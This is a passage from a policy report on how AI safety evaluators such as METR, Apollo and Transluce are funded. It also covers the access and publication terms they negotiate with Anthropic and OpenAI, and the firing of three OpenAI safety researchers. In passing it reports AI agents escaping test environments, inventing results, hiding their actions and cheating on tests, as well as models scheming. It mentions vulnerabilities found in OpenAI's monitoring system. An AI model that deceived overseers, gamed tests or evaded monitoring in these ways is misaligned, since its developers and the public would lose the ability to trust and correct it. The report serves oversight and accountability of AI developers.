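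| Donors halve their gifts | Loses $9 million from donors and $1 million from companies | The evaluator loses half its income |

The evaluator could cover the loss of the capped company money with a few months of reserves or one new donor. But if it counted the free tokens as income, companies would supply $5 million of its $23 million in support, or 22%. An evaluator that took no company money, with $20 million from donors and the same free tokens, would still get 13% of its support from companies.

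In the last row, the evaluator has $9 million from donors, so it can accept only $1 million from companies, which is 10% of the new $10 million total. It would have to turn away half its paid work just when it needed the money. The rule protects its independence, but its managers would be under pressure to suspend the cap.

A percentage cap for the whole organisation can also hide some employees' dependence on company money. The $2 million might pay the full salaries of the four people who test company models. Those four would have more to lose from an angry client than the organisation as a whole, unless the evaluator promised to keep them on with other money.

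Evaluators can depend less on free tokens by buying their own. Donors can help, as Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 when it gave Epoch AI $600,000 for compute. METR could probably pay for much of its own use. But money can't replace the access to unreleased models that companies voluntarily give METR.

### Money that comes through donors

An evaluator that refuses company money needs other funders, and AI safety has few large ones. Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million, or roughly 95%, of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts. Those figures exclude company fees, small gifts and a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size.

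Such support can change abruptly. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a June 2026 Substack article. The fall may only reflect the timing of a large grant. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million, enough for more than twelve years at its 2024 rate of spending. Redwood could hardly have replaced a funder of that size, whatever its policy on company money.

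Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also has personal and financial links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported these connections in March 2026 and disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's main funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant, but argued that nothing would prevent it. That article gives $336 million both as the foundation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011, so its totals are weak evidence of how concentrated the funding is.

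In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass made a much stronger accusation in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund foundations that supported METR, and that METR in turn gave Anthropic suspiciously positive reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarised the claims without checking them.

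Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. It later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which could have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself.

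The link to METR is weaker. METR's list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, although it ends with "many others". METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR has a more direct tie to Anthropic through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which it lists as a supporter. One of the fund's backers, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's ban on gifts from company employees, as worded on its donation page, does not mention investors.

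Moskovitz's reply answers the charge of personal enrichment, but a foundation can also benefit from a higher share price. If a damaging report lowered the value of a $7 billion stake by 1%, the foundation would have $70 million less to give away, about as much as METR raised in six months. Nobody has shown that such an interest affected a grant. A grantmaker who wanted to rule it out could sell the shares, or leave decisions about evaluators to people who don't know what the foundation owns.

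TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Berger gave a fuller defence in an interview with Semafor. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said. He argued that philanthropy suits this work because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". His denial is fair as a description of the past, since Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune.

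METR's rule may be a less accurate guide to its funding in future. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. METR would have to refuse a donation from one of these employees. But the rule would not obviously bar a gift that an employee made to a pooled fund without naming a recipient, if the fund's managers then chose METR.

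TNW points out that budgets for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' valuations, and a crash might come just as the companies were cutting their own safety spending. Evaluators could guard against this by asking for several years of funding upfront, in cash.

### Unwelcome findings

METR has published findings that the companies had reason to dislike. Its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their most capable internal models and a lot of private information for the study, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model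 repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by looking up hidden information.

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give METR access after the May report. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist investigate on its premises for six days. The later exercise against OpenAI's monitoring system found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* page lists no comparable later work on Google or Meta, but the page is incomplete and omits the *Frontier Risk Report* itself.

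Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. It says its work that year included the first published evidence that leading models can scheme, meaning pursue a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Apollo was still operating through a charitable sponsor then, so this work is weak evidence of how it will behave now that it has investors and a product to sell.

It is less clear whether METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic was unwelcome to the company. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The report came out weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut. The finding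 was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but investors might have welcomed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her and notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Refusing Anthropic's money gave METR no power over those redactions.

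These cases show that an unpaid evaluator can criticise a company and be invited back, but not that being unpaid was the reason. A company that expects a bad result can decline to invite anyone, and an evaluator that fears losing access can soften its wording, and the public would see neither decision. A fair comparison of how many faults paid and unpaid evaluators report would require both to test the same model with the same access.

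An evaluator that refuses company money can still be biased. Many of METR's donors probably give because they fear what advanced AI could do, and a report of 44 misbehaving agents is more likely to please them than a report of none. Staff also bring their own loyalties and grievances. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and Tom Cunningham, now on METR's technical staff, left OpenAI complaining that its economists were being drawn into advocacy.

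AI companies also already discuss findings like these in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported cases of their own agents breaking out of test environments, and a company can present such a discovery as proof that it takes safety seriously. Evidence that plaintiffs could use in court, like Meta's research on teenagers, would be a harder test of the evaluators' funding rules, but none of these assessments from inside a company produced any.

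## Access and publication terms for outside evaluators working inside AI companies

METR refuses money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models. A company can end that access as easily as it can end a grant, by taking back a laptop or not inviting the evaluator back. Outsiders may not notice the lost access, because the evaluator keeps its staff and budget.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, meaning third-party evaluators whose staff work inside the developer's offices or systems. These evaluators can read training records and question the researchers who built a model, which they couldn't do if they could only send it prompts. But the company sets the terms of their access, which determine how much the public learns.

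### How terms can limit an assessment

Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot developer, invites a nonprofit to spend eight weeks assessing how its chatbot treats teenagers. Neither pays the other. As in the dieting study, the chatbot still stops giving cautions when conversations get long.

Larkfield can protect itself most easily by limiting the scope of the evaluation. If it restricts the evaluators to short conversations, as a manager might restrict an in-house study, it will have nothing to redact. It could get a similar result by controlling who takes part. A company has to screen visitors who will see its secrets, but if Larkfield can reject anyone without giving a reason, it can turn away the one psychologist on the team who has studied eating disorders. It can also choose which employees the evaluators meet. An employee may know that managers dropped the tests of long conversations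 in March to save compute, but is unlikely to mention it with a manager in the room.

If the evaluators find the fault anyway, Larkfield can still limit or delay what they publish. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report might contain teenagers' messages or instructions for getting round a safeguard. The most important term is whether the evaluators may tell readers that something is missing. Without a note such as "Larkfield removed the evidence for our third conclusion", a report that omits that conclusion looks complete. Delay can do as much damage here as under a grant if Larkfield has the right to review the draft until the launch.

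If a Larkfield executive settles disputes over redactions, an evaluator who appeals is only asking the company to reconsider its own decision. An eight-week visit may also be too short for evaluators to learn which records to request, and those who hope to be invited back have a reason to avoid a dispute late in the visit.

### September's promises and October's negotiations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access", and the company said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

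In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in a Reuters story that The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

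Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are ordinary, but their effect depends on what the company may call confidential, as it did in Coca-Cola's agreements with universities. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk.

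The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who has seen one developer's methods could carry them to a rival. One remedy under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators as they work, but this would make staff less candid. Another is to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be manageable if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

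### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

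METR is in the top of three tiers. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require it to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself.

Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but have similar rights to publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

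The need for approval gives Anthropic the strongest control a sponsor can have over a finding. Anthropic justifies it as a stage for new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Weapons research gives a further reason for approval, since a careless detail could help an attacker. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has to write that review knowing that Anthropic will decide whether to grant them. This may not influence SecureBio, but fixed criteria for granting them would remove the doubt.

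METR's right to challenge redactions in public is valuable because METR can use it without asking anyone's permission, and because a public complaint would embarrass Anthropic. But no neutral person settles these disputes, and readers can't tell who is right because they can't see the removed passage.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators post permanent inspectors to the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gives it access voluntarily.

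### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said they would get some of the internal resources its own researchers have, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), depending on what each evaluation needed (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Each group has its own question to answer and its own terms.

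Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess.

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable document will often also contain intellectual property, which OpenAI could give as its reason.

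Apollo's most unusual term restricts publication of what employees say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. At Larkfield, an evaluator who heard over lunch that managers had dropped the tests of long conversations could report it only after getting Larkfield to confirm it or finding the gap in the test records. If Larkfield refused to confirm it and had kept no records, the public would learn only that the company had declined to attest to something.

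Employees misremember, exaggerate and speculate, so it is fair for an attestation rule to let a company correct mistakes before publication. But a journalist or auditor would normally ask the company for comment and then decide whether to trust the source. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publicly rely on a well-informed employee's account unless OpenAI agrees with it or a document proves it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can question the checkpoints and read the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack. METR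 and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system, but have not yet agreed on the assessment's scope.

Transluce will begin its review of OpenAI's internal tests in early December. It can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the review. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

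Transluce cannot publish results about the internal-only models. This may be the most restrictive term in any of the pilots, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can miss. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, but could not argue this after including the internal models. Transluce has not said whether it could publish its results about a model if OpenAI later released it.

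Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a body with power over the company will see even the results that the public cannot. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute an answer, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's part in the programme is closer to engineering than to inspection, though the work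 may well make models safer.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots that have published the most detail.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models working against their developers | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training |
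| Length | No fixed term reported | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Choice of people | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each team member |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI makes available |
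| Publication | No approval needed (the lowest tier needs it) | No approval needed, but employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | No approval needed, but nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can tell readers | The kind of information removed, and whether it agrees | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |
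| Disputes | METR can object in public | Apollo can explain the effect in public | OpenAI contact, then executives, then the Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's announcement also lets the company ask assessors to delay publication. Neither company has published a maximum delay.

### OpenAI's pilots and Altman's pledge

Many AI safety researchers said the pilots fell far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

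If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't authorised to talk to Apollo's assessors approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so the employee can't raise a concern about a safety test in confidence. This is probably the greatest practical difference from Anthropic's arrangement with METR. It could matter more than the number of documents assessors can see, because documents seldom record what a team decided not to test.

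Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers who said OpenAI had fired them, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching external auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already committed to more. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw the negotiations from inside the company.

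Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each group different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots as a first step but noted that none of the four addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

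This reply is a better defense of the pilots than of the pledge. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but standards were equally lacking in September, and Anthropic had given METR much broader terms a month before OpenAI announced its own. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI tied the pilots to its commitments under a White House agreement and did not mention Altman's promise.

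The pilots are still a large increase on what OpenAI allowed before. Six people working for four months comes to about 104 person-weeks, compared with six for the summer exercise that METR and Redwood Research carried out on OpenAI's monitoring system. A narrow question can also produce a clearer answer, and Apollo's four claims are specific enough for it to find one of them false. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, which will be an early test of whether the pilots lead to what Altman described.

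### Companies that could leave without notice

Before these agreements, evaluators worked under various terms, and METR has been unusually open about how such terms affected its reports. In early 2026 it ran the pilot that produced its *Frontier Risk Report* on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. In the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, but none could approve or reject the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

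METR let any company leave its pilot silently at any point before the company approved the use of its information. Suppose an evaluator finds 30 serious incidents at one company and 5 at each of three others, an average of about 11. If the company with 30 incidents leaves after seeing its private report, the average falls to 5, and readers have no reason to suspect that a fourth company took part. Four companies completed METR's pilot, and outsiders cannot know whether a fifth began it.

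METR gave companies the option to leave because it had to persuade them to try something new, and some might have refused without it. A better compromise for later rounds would be to announce the participants at the start, so that a company could still leave but everyone would know that it had.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was subjective. Several details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

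METR also acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as setting a high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

This is the clearest evidence so far that access can influence an evaluator that takes no company money. The evidence comes from METR itself, which stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons was a greater loss to the public, because a regulator or a business choosing a supplier would particularly want to know which company controlled its agents worst. But a company that expected to come last in a published ranking would have had a strong reason to withdraw silently.

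### Sixty-one private pages

OpenAI set stricter publication terms for METR and Redwood's exercise on its monitoring system. The exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, and the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises. They gave the company a 61-page report on the vulnerabilities they found, and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redacted information.

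The details were kept private for a good reason, since a public list of ways to get around a monitoring system could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. That doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't tell readers whether anything had been redacted, because a statement such as "OpenAI removed two passages" wouldn't help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations, and the November terms for Apollo and Transluce allow evaluators to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

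The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI told the researchers that it had by then patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Waiting for these repairs may explain much of the delay, though neither side has said so. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the vulnerabilities were patched. An agreement could give evaluators a few more days of access after the company reports a fix, so that they can check it.

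According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information, but the researchers insisted that the main conclusions had not changed. The researchers are the best judges of that, because few other people have seen both versions. Google's managers had earlier asked for a more positive tone in a paper on recommendation systems, and in that case the published claims changed as well.

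Limited time on site can keep findings out of a report even if the company redacts nothing, and it limited the Hugging Face investigation too. OpenAI at first allowed the researchers only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had too little time to read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the researchers, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

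### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

The most extensive known redactions were at Anthropic, which had the more generous terms. For METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company supplied internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

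METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Its agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from the public version, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether the report's conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did.

METR kept control of its conclusions and could publish its overall view of the risk freely. It also included a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss. In a summary that uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.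 This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because outside experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, a trustworthy summary would have been nearly as good as the evidence itself.

Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post that Chan and Huamani reported. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

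The argument about a roadmap is serious, but Anthropic's commercial interest favors the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which of the two determined it. The argument would also apply to nearly all the detailed evidence about why AI research is accelerating. If Anthropic is right, the public can never check that evidence for itself, and somebody else has to do it in private.

Following the model of the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of confidential air-pollution data, a second group of specialists could read METR's 100 pages under the same secrecy and say whether they agree. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

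The redactions did not prevent METR from publishing a conclusion that Anthropic might have disliked. After reading both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only an evaluator that has seen both versions can check whether the public one is misleading. Anthropic had been giving METR that access for a year. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its first sabotage risk report for a review that METR published in October 2025 (METR, 2025). For a review of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, it showed METR five passages that the public version omitted and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It later supplied a private supplement with an internal review and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review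 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Five missing passages in a company's own report are not directly comparable with the redactions in METR's, but the difference suggests that disputes will grow over evaluations of how fast a company is improving its models. The earlier reviews mainly assessed whether a particular model was dangerous, a question a company can often answer with test results. To measure the pace of improvement, an evaluator needs to know how the company improves its models, which is the information it most wants to keep secret.

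McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it does not show how the October terms work. Its redactions are still useful for testing those terms. The reported redaction categories for METR's embedded work are customer data, privileged information and model architecture, and figures on how efficiently a company trains its models do not obviously fit any of them. If Anthropic applies the categories as written, METR's next report of this kind should contain much more evidence. If similar passages are redacted again, either the categories are wider than they sound or Anthropic is interpreting them broadly, and METR will have the right to say so.

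### Common standards for access and publication

Every evaluator has so far had to negotiate its own terms with a company that can invite a different evaluator instead. Common rules would strengthen the evaluators' position, because a company that refused the rules would be rejecting a published standard, not just one group's request.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party assessments, covering the evaluator's independence, access and freedom to be open about the work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. The standard's immediate use is as a common checklist. If Apollo, METR and Transluce all recorded their terms in the same form, readers could see that one had interviewed employees freely and another only with permission. They could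 also see what an evaluator had been unable to examine, which a narrative report can easily omit.

Terms documented under AEF-1 are not necessarily good, and the Forum cannot compel a company to accept the minimum. Evaluators could enforce it by refusing work that falls short, but the public would then lose whatever those assessments would have found, and a company might hire a less demanding firm. The standard would have more force if large customers, insurers or governments asked for assessments that met it.

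The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms for METR go a long way towards meeting the first and last proposals, while OpenAI's restrictions on conversations conflict with the first. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter, which RBC-Ukraine also reported, calling for full independence, broad access to models and protection for auditors from retaliation by the companies.

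The 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* aims, in the longer term, to turn these visits into something like a profession. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness group until 2024. Brundage and colleagues define auditing as third parties rigorously checking developers' safety and security claims, and checking their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

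OpenAI's pilots resemble the limited kind of audit. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to continuous checking, but neither would reliably expose deception, because both depend on the company to provide honest records and let the evaluators stay. Knowing an audit's level would let readers see how much its conclusions depend on trusting the company, which the term "deep access" doesn't convey.

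To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes disclosure of their financial relationships with developers, standard terms of engagement, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and companies, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Standard terms are the most relevant to the disputes of 2026. If every evaluator worked under the same terms, Anthropic could not require SecureBio but not METR to get its approval before publishing, and OpenAI could not let one group publish what another had to leave out.

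Cooling-off periods are harder to apply in such a small field. Several of the people best able to judge AI companies' safety work, including METR's founder, have worked at such a company. A rule that barred them from evaluating any developer for years could leave outside evaluators without the expertise to know what to ask for. A narrower rule could bar them only from assessing a recent employer.

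The payment proposals would change little for METR or for Transluce's OpenAI pilot, because neither involves company fees. They would matter more if assessments became routine and commercial firms did most of them. One such firm, Accenture's Faculty, is negotiating to evaluate Anthropic's models. Standard terms could require a developer to keep an auditor for a fixed number of years, so that it could not replace the auditor over one report, and to publicly state its reasons for ending an engagement early.

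## Protection for staff, company boards and duties set by law

When a company ends one of its own studies, usually only its staff know, unlike when it ends an outside evaluator's visit. Much of the evidence about compute shortages and blocked papers at AI companies came from staff, including the half a dozen people who said the Superalignment team's requests had been refused and the employee who said Google DeepMind had blocked two papers.

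Safeguards on funding depend on someone inside the company being able to report a breach. Suppose the AI company Larkfield promises its safety team 10% of its compute every quarter and gives it 4%. The team would notice within weeks, while customers and regulators would still be relying on the announcement. A researcher who wants to report the shortfall would have to consider whether Larkfield can fire her, take back her shares or sue her, and whether anyone who could act would listen. She would know that the compute didn't arrive, but probably not why.

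### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, according to a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Developers read this written reasoning to catch a model planning to misbehave, and some newer designs make it harder to read. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) had asked OpenAI why it released its Astra model after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor.

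Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni also worked on. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for pacing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

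The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, citing sources who said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not identify the researchers, the organisation or the information, as Common Dreams reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

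On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to members of OpenAI's board and to its safety bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI designs that are harder to monitor. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked it to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

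Each of the fired researchers gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the reason he was given, without details or anything in writing, was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) includes his full post.

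Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied sharing any and invited the company to put its concerns in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed the access for earlier work and couldn't get IT staff to remove it afterwards. According to the letter, she told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email.

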